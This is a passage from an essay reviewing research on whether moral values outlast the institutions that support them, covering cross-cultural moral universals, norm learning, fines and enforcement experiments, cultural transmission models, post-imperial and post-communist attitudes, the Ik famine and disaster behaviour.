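Infants may be too young to show what morality they were born with, so another approach is to look for values that recur wherever people live. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, meaning situations in which everyone involved can gain. For example, two people who both want a field can fight over it, which harms both, or accept that it belongs to whoever had it first. Using game theory, the mathematics of such situations, they predict that every society will consider seven kinds of conduct good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

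They tested this on 60 societies from six regions of the world, using an archive of descriptions by anthropologists and other observers. Their search produced 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read all of them, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked those that seemed relevant. They found 962 cases in which a source described one of the seven kinds of conduct as good or bad, and the source called it good in 961. The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

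The near-perfect score is a little less impressive than it looks, because the readers counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Still, Curry and colleagues looked for societies that condemned any of the seven values and found none, which is hard to reconcile with the view that morality can take any form. They found most of the values in most of the societies. The gaps may partly reflect that some societies are less well documented, since they tended to find more values in societies with more paragraphs of text.

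*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value. The program detected family values in 80% of the societies, group loyalty in 90% and fairness in 47%. These figures are too high. In paragraphs that people had already read, the program correctly identified 110 references to family values but also reported 469 that were not there. It detected fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while human readers had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overcounting but argue that it should be about equal in the original and new societies, so the values are probably about as common in both. Their study modestly supports the earlier one, but the passages it quotes are more informative than its percentages. One describes the !Kung San of southern Africa, who, according to their ethnographer,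 attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead of brave warriors.

None of this shows whether the shared values are inborn. Bloom, in a published comment on the 60-society study, noted that Curry and colleagues make no specific claims about what is innate, learned or chosen. They attribute morality to a mixture of "instincts, intuitions, inventions, and institutions". Alfano and colleagues compare moral rules to eating utensils, which vary in kind but do the same job. The comparison also shows how a value could be widespread without being inborn. People in many places have made spoons because everyone has to eat, without being born with the idea. Every society in the archive also had institutions, if only rules of kinship and ownership, so the archive cannot show which values would remain without them.

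Respect for property was the most widespread of the seven, present in 90% of the 60 societies. But Curry and colleagues observed that societies varied considerably in who could own things, and in whether they could own land, movable goods or other people. A general respect for possession may well have an innate basis, but most of what people care about in property depends on local rules.

Societies also appeared to rank the shared values differently. Some put family before the group, and others did the reverse. In some, the duty to take revenge was overwhelming, while others set it aside to keep the peace. Curry and colleagues call this an impression, since they recorded only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it. If the impression is correct, a society could change its morality a great deal without losing any of the seven values.

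### Born to learn norms

The economist Herbert Gintis took a middle position in another comment on the 60-society study, in which people inherit a moral sense but learn the rules. He argued that other animals have the rules of their social life in their genes, while humans make up their rules and change them. But people can live by invented rules, in his view, only if they have a moral sense, which makes them glad to follow the rules, ashamed to break them and offended when others do.

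In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human groups have long punished people who broke local norms and rewarded those who kept them, so natural selection favoured people who learned norms quickly and came to care about them. He calls the result a norm psychology. It prepares children to expect rules, work them out from what others do, and internalise them. Most of the rules' content comes from the group, so the same child could grow up to consider revenge a duty in one society and a disgrace in another.

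Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) showed young children how to play a new game, then had a puppet join in and play it differently. Three-year-olds often took one adult's demonstration as a rule for everybody, protesting and telling the puppet how the game should go even though its mistake did them no harm.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes accepts that children do such things but doubts that they inherit a specialised capacity for it. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that several distinctively human ways of thinking are cultural inventions passed from one generation to the next, like reading, for which people develop a mental mechanism only through years of practice. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), she applies this idea to norms. She argues that humans inherit general learning processes that they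 share with many other species, and that their explicit thinking about rules, such as judging that an act is forbidden or explaining why, develops from their dealings with other people in childhood.

The puppet experiment cannot show whether Henrich or Heyes is right, because by the age of three a child has heard adults correct and explain her behavior thousands of times. The study of newborns in Catania cannot show this either, because Heyes accepts that infants are born more interested in people than in other things, and a newborn can look longer at one animation than another without understanding any rules. The question remains open, and the answer affects how much people would lose if their institutions disappeared.

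If James and the evolutionary psychologists are right about the content of morality, much of it should survive the loss of institutions. People who grew up without courts or churches would still favour their relatives, resent cheats and feel ashamed in front of those they respect, but they would have to find new ways to settle conflicts among these feelings.

If Henrich is right, people would keep making norms and caring about them, but those norms could change considerably within a generation or two, because children would learn from whoever was around them. This would fit the weak version of the argument. Recovery would also be possible, because a population that learns norms quickly can adopt good new ones as readily as bad ones.

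Heyes's account allows for a deeper loss, in which children grow up less able to think in terms of rules at all. This might happen if adults stopped correcting them, giving them reasons and talking about how others behave. The children would then have to rebuild that ability before they could replace one set of norms with another. This comes closest to the strong version, in which values collapse. But a great deal of ordinary conversation would have to disappear, not just a few formal institutions, because parents can keep telling their children to share even in a country without courts.

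### Values that need more support than others

Attachment to kin seems to depend least on institutions. Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect this, since an animal's relatives are likely to carry copies of the genes that lead it to help them, and biologists find such behaviour in many species. Curry and colleagues found that 47 of the 60 societies they studied treated it as a moral good. Infants also seem to take help as a sign that the helper cares about the particular individual it helped, rather than that it is helpful in general. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* reports that infants who had seen one character help another expected it to help again in a new situation, but only when the recipient was the same.

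Returning favours to people one knows probably comes next. Curry and colleagues found reciprocity, including revenge, in 72% of the societies. Partners who expect to meet again have reason to deal fairly even where nobody enforces it. How people understand a favour still varies. One ethnographer reported that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt, while another reported that they regard help as free and a later favour as a new act of good will.

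Impartial treatment of strangers looks much more fragile. Curry and colleagues found fairness in only 9 of the 60 societies, partly because they defined it strictly, counting the division of a resource to settle or prevent a dispute but not general praise for sharing. But they also suggest that duties to kin, group and superiors were more common because people in these societies dealt with them more often than with anonymous strangers of equal standing. If so, how much people value fairness depends on how they live, and they might value it less if they no longer needed to deal with strangers.

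Honesty towards strangers is harder to assess because truth-telling was not among the seven kinds of conduct, but the passages on theft offer a hint. Curry and colleagues defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", and Alfano and colleagues found several peoples who admired theft from outsiders. Among the Bedouin, taking an enemy's cattle was a source of pride. On the island of Wogeo, off New Guinea, relatives laughed when boys stole vegetables from another village, and took it as proof of the boys' courage. People who think like this have a rule against theft, but they need some further reason, such as law, trade or religion can supply, to extend it to outsiders.

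Alfano and colleagues also quote an account of Greek villagers who did not believe that anyone, even a brother, could act fairly out of principle when his own interests were at stake. They relied on drawing lots, which left no room for favouritism. The villagers must have wanted fair outcomes to some extent, or they would not have used lots. But they trusted the procedure more than they trusted one another, and if it had disappeared, children growing up afterwards would have had few examples of impartial conduct to learn from.

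## Whether institutions form values or only enforce behaviour

The Greek villagers who drew lots got fair outcomes without relying on anyone's sense of fairness. If all institutions worked like that, rules would affect only conduct, as a strict reading of North implies, and step 3 of the argument would be false. Bringing back a lost rule would then restore the conduct.

If institutions also form values, people should go on acting differently where their rules do not apply, or after those rules have gone. People may carry habits they learned under one set of rules into other settings, and children may adopt values from their parents and other adults. People may also follow a norm because they expect others to follow it, so a change in the rules can have a lasting effect if it changes what they expect. Habits, upbringing and expectations change at very different speeds, so how long a value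 would take to disappear depends on which of them supports it.

### Habits carried into new settings

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether people who get used to cooperating when it benefits them keep cooperating when it doesn't. Participants first played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, games in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 4 units, and if both defected, each earned 1. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 or 6 units, depending on the version, and the other player earned nothing. Defecting therefore always earns more in a single round, but cooperating can earn more overall if the same two players will meet again.

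In one version, each pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another round together, and most people learned to cooperate. In the other version, the chance was 1 in 8, and most learned to defect. This stage took less than 20 minutes. The researchers adjusted the starting payments so that people in the cooperative version did not finish the stage richer than the others.

The participants then played several games once each with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, one player receives 100 units and may give some to another player, who cannot respond. Among 96 people in the laboratory, those from the cooperative version gave 22.7% on average and those from the other version 9.5%. Fear of retaliation cannot explain the difference, but the givers might have assumed the recipient was as kind or selfish as the people they had just met. The researchers therefore repeated the test online with 237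 people, who knew that the recipient had not played the first stage. They gave 27.4% after the cooperative version and 16.5% after the other.

In a further experiment with 122 people, those who had been in the cooperative version were also more willing to spend their own money to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that the first stage probably changed people's preferences as well as their beliefs about others.

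It is less clear that the first stage changed participants' values. They also answered three questions with tempting wrong answers. The first stage had a clear effect on people who got at least one question wrong, but not on the 31 who got all three right. This suggests that people had picked up a habit they could override by thinking, which is not yet a value. In Hodgson's account, habit comes first, followed by reasons and feelings. The experiment is good evidence for the habit, and participants' willingness to pay for punishment is some evidence for the feelings, but there is no evidence for the reasons.

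The habit may also fade quickly. In two similar experiments that Peysakhovich and Rand discuss, cooperation dropped sharply when the rules stopped supporting it and then declined further. They reply that people outside the laboratory live under the same rules every day, which keeps renewing the habit. That is a fair defence of their result, but it implies that the habit would weaken if daily practice stopped.

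They had no comparison group that skipped the first stage, so they could not tell whether one version made people kinder or the other made them meaner. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) included such a group in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*. Their participants played two identical games side by side, in groups of four, for 20 rounds. Each player had 20 points per game and could put some of them into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. In some groups, one game had a rule that anyone who put in less than a set minimum lost all their income from that game for the round.

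In an experiment with two games, a minimum contribution rule raised contributions in the game it covered. It also raised them in the other game, by about 30 to 40% as much. After the rule ended, people who had played under it still contributed more than those who had not, even in a group of strangers. They expected more from others and were more willing to match what others gave. It made little difference whether the players had voted for the minimum or the experimenters had imposed it.

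Enforcement can also make people less honest. *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* (Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval, 2021) describes a study in Lyon in which an actor followed passengers off buses and trams, pretended to find a five-euro note behind them, and asked whether they had dropped it. Of the 708 passengers, those who had just been through a ticket inspection were more likely to take the note, whether or not they had paid their fare. The effect grew with the number of inspectors, perhaps because a large team made cheating seem common. The transport company decided where to inspect, so the passengers who met inspectors may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not observe. But the passengers were making ordinary journeys and did not know they were being studied.

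All three studies are evidence against the view that rules affect only the conduct they cover. They also suggest that the direction of the effect depends on what people learn about each other under the rule. Players in the laboratory saw others contribute, while passengers in Lyon saw inspectors looking for cheats.

### A fine for collecting children late

A rule can also weaken a norm that was already working. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. The contract did not mention a penalty. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels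 an hour at the time.

The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine and about 16 during the twelve weeks it applied. They then withdrew the fine without giving a reason, and the average over the last four weeks was almost 19. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

The best-known explanation is that the fine displaced a norm. Parents had seen the teacher who waited as doing them a favour, and they thought it wrong to take advantage of her. Once they were charged, they saw the extra time as a service they could buy, and they kept seeing it that way after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini call this "once a commodity, always a commodity". In support, they cite another of their experiments, in which people did worse on an intelligence test when they earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer than when nobody mentioned payment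 for answers.

Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation that involves no norms. Parents may have come on time because they did not know what would happen if they were late too often; the centre might, for example, have refused to keep the child. They would have learned from the small fine that the manager would do nothing worse, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. A third possibility is that the fine moved the centres from one stable pattern to another. A late parent causes hardly any extra trouble if the teacher is already waiting for other children, so when many parents are late, each has less reason to hurry. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot decide from their data between the explanation based on norms and the one based on information.

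The effect may not be common, either. When other researchers later described the day-care situation in an online survey, respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when it ended. People may not act as they predict in a survey, but the original study covered only ten centres in one part of one city.

Even if the first explanation is right, the parents may not have changed their values. A father could have cared throughout about being considerate to teachers, but stopped thinking that lateness was inconsiderate. He would have lost the norm that applied this value to lateness, but kept the value itself. The weak version of the argument predicts this kind of change, though this example is a small one. It also shows that restoring an old arrangement may not restore the conduct that went with it, because people remember what happened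 in between.

### What parents pass on

Laboratory games last minutes and the day-care study lasted 20 weeks, but people acquire most of their values over a whole childhood. Economists have models of how this changes a population over generations. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier adapted a simple one from biology and anthropology in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001). Suppose a share q of adults hold a certain value, such as a duty to look after one's parents, and each adult has one child. Parents who hold the value pass it on directly with some probability, and parents who do not hold it pass on their indifference with some other probability. A child who does not take after the parent copies an adult picked at random, who holds the value with probability q.

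Adding up these cases gives a short equation for how the share changes:

dq/dt = q(1 − q)d

Here t is time in generations, and d is the first probability minus the second. If parents with the value succeed half the time and parents without it succeed 70% of the time, d is −0.2. When nearly everyone agrees, q(1 − q) is small, and even children who do not take after their parents mostly copy someone with the same value.

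Suppose that 90% of people hold the value at first and that d is −0.2. The odds of holding it are then 9 to 1, and according to the equation they are multiplied by e^−0.2, or about 0.82, in each generation. They would reach 1 to 1, with half of people holding the value, after ln 9 ÷ 0.2 generations, or about 11. At 25 to 30 years per generation, that is roughly 300 years. In the first generation the share would fall only from 90% to about 88%, which a survey could easily miss.

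The number used for d is only an illustration. Even in the most extreme case, where parents who hold the value never pass it on directly and other parents always pass on their own, the share of people who hold it would take between two and three generations to fall below one half.

If d stays fixed, one side eventually disappears. Bisin and Verdier thought this unrealistic because parents can decide how hard to try to pass on their values. They assumed "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents want their children to live well but judge this by their own preferences. Bisin and Verdier (2023) explain in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* that parents whose values are common can leave much of the teaching to other people, while parents whose values are rare have to make more effort because their children will otherwise pick up the majority's values. The result is a stable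 mixture in which each group's share depends on how much its members would mind if their children turned out like the other group. If believers in the duty would mind three times as much as non-believers, they end up as 75% of the population.

The same mechanism could preserve cooperation. Alberto Bisin, Giorgio Topa and Thierry Verdier show in *Cooperation as a Transmitted Cultural Trait* that, under some conditions, parents' efforts can keep cooperative people in a population where any two people meet only once and could gain by cheating.

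Institutions can enter this model by changing what parents care about. Suppose machines look after old people so well that parents who believe in the duty care only half as much as before whether their children do. The share of believers would then settle at 60% instead of 75%, which is a real change but far from a collapse, and the decline would take generations. The result is different if parents give up when their values become rare and try harder when other adults support them. Bisin and Verdier note that this pattern pushes a population towards uniformity, so a value that fell far enough could disappear.

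In all these versions, adults never change their minds, so a population changes only as children replace their elders. Children can also see what other adults value. Either assumption could be wrong, and both make change look slower than it might be.

### Norms that can tip

Norms can change much faster than this. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they should. Someone who follows the norm without valuing it, like the brother who visits his father only while people are watching, will stop when those expectations change.

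The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that such conduct can be sensitive to small differences between individuals. In an imaginary village of 100 people, each person will drop a custom once a certain number of others have. One person will drop it regardless, the next needs to see one other do so, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person's example persuades the second, the two of them persuade the third, and eventually the whole village gives up the custom. If the person who needed one example needed two instead, nobody would follow the first person and the custom would survive, even though the villagers' attitudes would be almost the same.

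In 2018, Damon Centola and three colleagues produced this kind of tipping in an experiment. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and suggested a name for it, and they earned money if their names matched. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people whom they had told to always use a different name. These people had little effect when they made up less than about a quarter of the group, but at about a quarter or more, most or all of the others switched to the new name.

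The participants had no reason to care which name won, so the experiment is better evidence about conventions than about values. People who would feel guilty about breaking a norm presumably hold out longer, so a quarter may not always be enough. But norms that people take seriously can also disappear quickly. The political scientist Gerry Mackie cites figures from one rural district of China, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% to almost none between 1889 and 1919. He argues that families could stop because they pledged together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

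Tipping and upbringing can also combine, because children copy what they see adults do. Suppose again that 90% of adults believe in looking after their parents, but the custom has tipped and only 30% still visibly do it. All parents, whether or not they hold the value, pass on their own attitude half the time. Since d is then zero, the transmission equation predicts no change. But if the other half of children copy what other adults do instead of what they privately believe, only 30% of that half adopt the value. The share who hold it then falls from 90% to 60% in one generation.

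The numbers are invented, and children learn from what adults tell them as well as what adults do. Still, the example shows how a value could decline much faster than the transmission equation implies, even though no adult has given it up. The daughter who cooks for her father may believe in the duty all her life. If machines take over the cooking and she visits less, her own children can still learn the duty from her, but other people's children no longer see her practise it.

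### Values and institutions as a joint equilibrium

In the arguments so far, institutions shape values. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson also treat institutions as the cause, arguing that poor countries often have institutions that let a small elite take wealth from everyone else. If distrust of strangers were only a sensible response to such institutions, better institutions would soon reduce it.

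In an appendix surveying this literature, Kazeev and Phan reject the idea that values merely reflect the institutions of the day. They cite studies that trace differences in trust to events such as the African slave trades, even though the institutions responsible had long since disappeared. They also cite a 2015 research survey by Alberto Alesina and Paola Giuliano, who conclude that culture and institutions sustain each other.

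In *The Scope of Cooperation* (2008), the economist Guido Tabellini models one way institutions could form values. In his model, parents choose which values to pass on, and adults vote on how strictly to enforce honest dealing. Where enforcement is strong, honesty puts children at little disadvantage, so more parents teach it, and honest adults then vote to keep enforcement strong. Where enforcement starts out weak, parents have less reason to teach honesty, and their children grow up to vote for weak enforcement. Two societies with the same economic opportunities can therefore develop very different values and enforcement because they started from different conditions.

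Expectations can also keep a society from changing. Kazeev and Phan take an example from the economists Karla Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz. If everyone believes that the system is rigged, hardly anyone will start a business that depends on trusting strangers. Someone who tries will probably fail, and others will take the failure as proof that they were right. If reformers change the law but not these expectations, people often carry on as before.

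This is partly reassuring about step 4. If values and expectations can outlast a change in the rules, people might keep behaving decently for some time after an institution weakened, and might even rebuild it. But the same mechanism would make a bad outcome hard to reverse. In Tabellini's model, a generation that grew up without good enforcement would not vote to bring it back.

The evidence of persistence also bears on step 3. If the slave trades still affect how much people trust each other, values do not simply follow current incentives. The trades must also have changed those values in the first place, deeply enough for parents to pass the change on to their children. Both points contradict the strict enforcement view. The strong version of the argument also looks less likely.

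Kazeev and Phan have a reason to stress how resistant values are to change, since they want AI held to standards that do not depend on what people currently prefer. Acemoglu and Robinson explain persistence differently in *Culture, Institutions and Social Equilibria* (2021). They argue that every culture contains many ideas that people can combine in different ways, and that people can rearrange them quickly when politics or institutions change. On this account, a society's values may look durable only because its institutions have not changed much. Surveys of stable societies cannot show whether they are right, because both explanations predict that values will persist as long as the institutions do.

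## What happened to values where institutions ended or weakened

The easiest way to see whether values last without the institutions behind them is to compare people who lost an institution with similar people nearby who kept it or never had it. A few historical events come close to allowing this comparison, including the fall of an empire and the reunification of Germany. Other evidence comes from a famine, disasters and surveys of countries where people are losing trust in their institutions.

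### Attitudes that outlived a state

The Habsburg Empire ruled much of central and eastern Europe until it broke up in 1918. The historian A. J. P. Taylor called its officials "fairly honest, quite hard-working, and generally high-minded". Ottoman and Russian officials rarely had that reputation. Becker, Boeckh and colleagues asked in *The empire is dead, long live the empire!* whether this difference still affects how people deal with courts and police. The old Habsburg border runs through present-day Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro. Within each country, people on both sides of the border have lived under the same formal institutions for generations, so present-day laws cannot explain a difference between them.

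Among people in a 2006 survey who lived within 200 kilometres of each other on opposite sides of the former Habsburg border, those on the Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and were less likely to bribe them. The differences are small, a few percentage points in the share of people who completely distrust the police, but they remained 88 years after the empire ended.

A general contrast between west and east could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers checked for this, as two of them explain in VoxEU's *Habsburg Empire and long half life economic institutions*. They drew imaginary borders 100 kilometres inside and outside the real one and found no difference across either. They also found that the two sides of the real border had similar-sized towns and similar access to trade routes in the Middle Ages. The empire therefore probably caused the difference.

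It is less clear that a value survived. People on the Habsburg side did not trust other people more, join more civic organisations, or have more confidence in their president or parliament. They differed only in their dealings with local officials. If the police there do take fewer bribes, people who trust them are just well informed, and officials have some reason to stay honest where everyone expects it. This pattern could last even if people on the Habsburg side cared no more about honesty than people across the line. How long a place had belonged to the empire also made no difference, which would be odd if people had internalised a value over generations of good government.

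The courts and police also continued after 1918, under new states. The study is therefore evidence of what people still value when one government replaces another, but not of what they would value without courts.

Results from Croatia are more mixed. For centuries the Habsburgs ran a strip of land there, the Military Frontier, as a defence against the Ottomans, and its peasants owed them military service. *History matters* reports that, compared with people just outside this strip, people inside it trust public authorities more but bribe officials more often and trust each other less. Much of the fighting in the 1990s took place in the same area, which makes the cause hard to identify. Still, the empire may not have left the same legacy everywhere.

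East Germany is a more recent case, and its old system ended within a year. In 1990, after more than four decades of communist rule, East Germans became citizens of the Federal Republic. *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2005) compared their attitudes with those of West Germans, using a household survey from 1997 and 2002. The survey asked whether people's financial security in situations such as old age, sickness and unemployment should be up to the state, to private individuals and companies, or to both.

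East Germans favoured a larger role for the state than West Germans did, even when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared people in similar economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. This is good evidence that communism changed people's attitudes, because a regional difference that predated the war would have no obvious reason to grow with the years a person spent under communism. Attitudes in East and West were also converging, and the researchers calculated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations.

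That now looks optimistic for most of the questions. In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to hold the state responsible for supporting groups such as the unemployed and the sick. The gap narrowed by about 4 to 6 points over the next five years. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, the gap had narrowed much further only for support of the unemployed. For support of the sick, it had narrowed by just 1.5 points in fifteen years, to 9.8 points. At that rate, it would take another 98 years to close (9.8 ÷ 1.5 × 15).

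On four of the five questions, most of the narrowing since 1997 came from West Germans, who had come to favour a larger role for the state. Individuals also changed less than the averages suggest. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, there was no significant convergence after 2002. The later narrowing came mainly from younger people replacing older ones.

Some of the difference also appeared among people who had never lived under communism. Germans born in the 1990s were more likely to think the state was responsible for supporting families and old people if at least one parent had lived in East Germany. Being born in the east made no measurable difference by itself. This looks like the direct transmission from parent to child in Bisin and Verdier's model. But the sample had fewer than 900 young people, and on the other three questions the effect of having an eastern parent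 was too weak to distinguish from chance.

An opinion about who should pay for pensions is not quite a value either. People may want the state to pay because they care about equality, or because they saw what happened to jobs in the east after 1990. The first survey came seven years after reunification, so some of the attitude may have formed after communism ended. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* also mentions indoctrination as a possible cause. If the attitude came partly from this deliberate teaching, living under state provision alone might not have had the same effect.

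### A strong state and weaker rule-following

If Gehlen was right, people whose ancestors lived under strong institutions should have internalised rules more firmly than people whose ancestors had no state. Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, found the opposite in central Africa. In the early 17th century an outsider named Shyaam united villages and small chiefdoms into the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The kingdom had juries, courts of appeal, a police force, taxes and a council that could veto the king's orders.

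The Kuba state expanded until it reached the surrounding rivers. The Lele lived across one of these rivers. They traced their descent to the same mythical ancestor as the central Kuba but never had a state. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who lived among them, wrote that nobody in a Lele village could give orders and expect others to obey.

Lowes and colleagues ran their experiments in 2013 and 2014 in Kananga, a city about 300 kilometres by road from the old Kuba capital. People from both groups now live there under the same authorities, so any difference in their behaviour more likely comes from something they brought with them than from the rules around them.

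Each of 499 participants sat alone in a tent with thirty banknotes totalling 3,000 francs, worth two to three days' wages, and a die with three black sides and three white ones. Before each roll, the participant silently decided which colour stood for herself and which for another recipient, such as another resident of the city or the provincial government. She then put a note into the envelope that the die indicated. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but honest players would give away 1,500 francs on average.

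Cheating was common in every group, and participants gave away only about 1,000 francs on average. The 80 Kuba participants gave away about 110 francs less than everyone else. The fairest comparison is between the Lele and the central Kuba, because they probably shared a culture before the kingdom existed. The central Kuba gave away about 165 francs less than the Lele, after adjusting for age, sex and the year of the experiment.

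In a second game, participants divided ten banknotes between two envelopes, again in private, and some pocketed a few. Eight of the 80 Kuba (10%) stole at least once, compared with 3.8% of the others. With so few thieves, the exact ratio means little, but the result agrees with the first game. The Kuba seemed to care less about following the rule, but they did not seem less kind, since they gave about as much as the others when they were free to choose an amount.

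To explain this, Lowes and colleagues use Tabellini's model, in which parents have less reason to teach their children to dislike cheating if courts will make the children behave well anyway. When the researchers asked which qualities children should learn at home, the central Kuba chose those related to following rules, such as obedience and a feeling of responsibility, 16 percentage points less often than the Lele did. For qualities such as imagination and independence, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

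The same model can also predict that good enforcement encourages honesty, depending on which dealings the courts police. Parents have less need to teach honesty when courts enforce it between neighbours, but more reason to teach it when courts make it safe to deal with strangers.

The timing weakens this explanation, because the kingdom lost its independence to colonial rule around 1900, more than a century before the experiments. If Kuba parents taught less honesty because the king's courts kept people honest, they should have started teaching more of it once those courts lost their power. They may have been slow to adjust, or the kingdom may have affected rule-following in another way. Lowes and colleagues also stress that they studied one state and cannot tell which of its institutions made the difference.

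Even so, their study is evidence against the idea that strong institutions always strengthen the matching values. It also suggests that a value could fade while the institution still worked well. Nobody would notice the loss until the courts failed, because until then the courts would keep people's conduct in order.

### Famine and disaster

The most famous account of a people losing their values concerns the Ik of the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he called them "the loveless people" and described parents who abandoned their children. He was so appalled that he wanted the authorities to round the Ik up and resettle them in small groups far from home, so that their culture would die out. If he had been right, the Ik would have been good evidence for the strong version of the argument,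 in which values collapse.

Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, checked his claims with fieldwork and the dictator game. They gave each of 120 adults twenty coins, together worth about a day's wage, to divide with an anonymous member of their community. The 30 people who heard only these instructions gave away 23.3% on average. The average in 17 similar studies in other societies was 35.4%, but results varied so widely that any figure from about 19% to 52% would have been unsurprising.

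Another 30 people heard that the recipient was in need and answered questions about earth spirits, which many Ik believe bring trouble to those who do not share. This group gave significantly more. Mentioning only the need or only the spirits made no reliable difference.

The game shows that the Ik are within the normal range, though towards its lower end. The participants were whichever adults were in the village that day, and some may have found it strange to share cash with someone they could not see. Townsend's observations of daily life are better evidence. Households regularly shared food, clothes and money. The Ik felt obliged to take in any other Ik who badly needed a home, and they had accepted a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid them. They also thought it right to share more in the dry season, when food runs short.

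Townsend and colleagues think that Turnbull mistook the effects of a severe famine in 1965 and 1966 for a culture of selfishness. In their view, the Ik had become too weak to cooperate, and their generosity returned within 50 years. It may have returned sooner, or the Ik may have lost less of it than Turnbull thought. The linguist Bernd Heine, who visited in 1983, found many errors in Turnbull's book and sometimes felt that he "was dealing with an entirely different people". Nobody measured how generous the Ik were before or during the famine, so we can't tell how far their norms had collapsed. Their values may also have changed less than their behavior, since a mother who abandons a child she cannot feed may still love it.

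The Ik's recovery is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how people would behave in abundance. Famine left the Ik unable to help one another when they most needed help, and they had good reason to share again once food returned. If machines provided for everyone, people would be able to help one another but would have much less reason to.

Disasters are shorter than famines, but they can stop police, courts and shops from working almost overnight. The sociologists Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, spent decades studying how people behave in disasters. They found that panic and looting are much rarer than most people expect, and that survivors usually start rescuing one another before officials arrive.

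Many of the worst news stories about New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which described a city overrun by violent gangs, turned out to be false. *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* (Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli, 2006) found that some people looted but many more helped. In one working-class neighbourhood, eleven friends got their own families out, then took boats and searched for stranded neighbours for about two weeks. They lived on food and water from abandoned houses and called themselves the "Robin Hood Looters". They also made rules for themselves, including that nobody would carry a weapon.

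Quarantelli himself documented an exception, the widespread looting on the Caribbean island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Another exception is Montreal, where criminals robbed six banks and crowds looted about a hundred shops when the police went on strike for a day in October 1969. Montreal had lost its police without a disaster to bring people together. A shared danger may therefore prevent some of the crime that police normally prevent, in which case disasters make people look less dependent on institutions than they are.

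The Robin Hood Looters had also grown up in a city with schools, courts and churches, and they could expect those to reopen. Their behavior is good evidence that adults can keep their norms, and even make new ones, through a few weeks without much official order. But that is far too short a time to affect what children learn.

### Falling trust in institutions

Institutions often weaken slowly instead of ending, and researchers most commonly track this through surveys of trust. *Does political distrust drive democratic backsliding?* (Valgarðsson, 2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Valgarðsson and colleagues that combines 50 survey projects from 143 countries. Across democracies, trust in parliament fell by about 9 percentage points between 1990 and 2019. It declined in about 36 democracies, including the United States, France, Brazil and South Korea.

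Trust in governments and political parties also fell, but trust in the police, the legal system and the civil service mostly stayed about the same or rose. The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world* lists some exceptions. Political trust rose in Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, while trust in the legal system fell in many countries in eastern Europe and Latin America, and more recently seems to have fallen in the United States.

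Trust differs especially sharply between institutions in the United States. In 2024, only 23% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, according to the Pew Research Center, and the figure had been about that low for more than 15 years. But the military still enjoys relatively high confidence, according to WashU's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*, which draws on a 2025 Gallup report. Trust in political institutions also depends on which party is in power, so some of the year-to-year changes reflect only who won the last election.

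People can lose trust in an institution and still value its purpose. Someone may distrust parliament because she cares about honest government and thinks its members are corrupt. In the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), researcher Will Jennings says that support for democratic ideals remains high and that people may want more democracy. Valgarðsson adds that people who distrust politicians are no more likely than others to say they favour autocracy.

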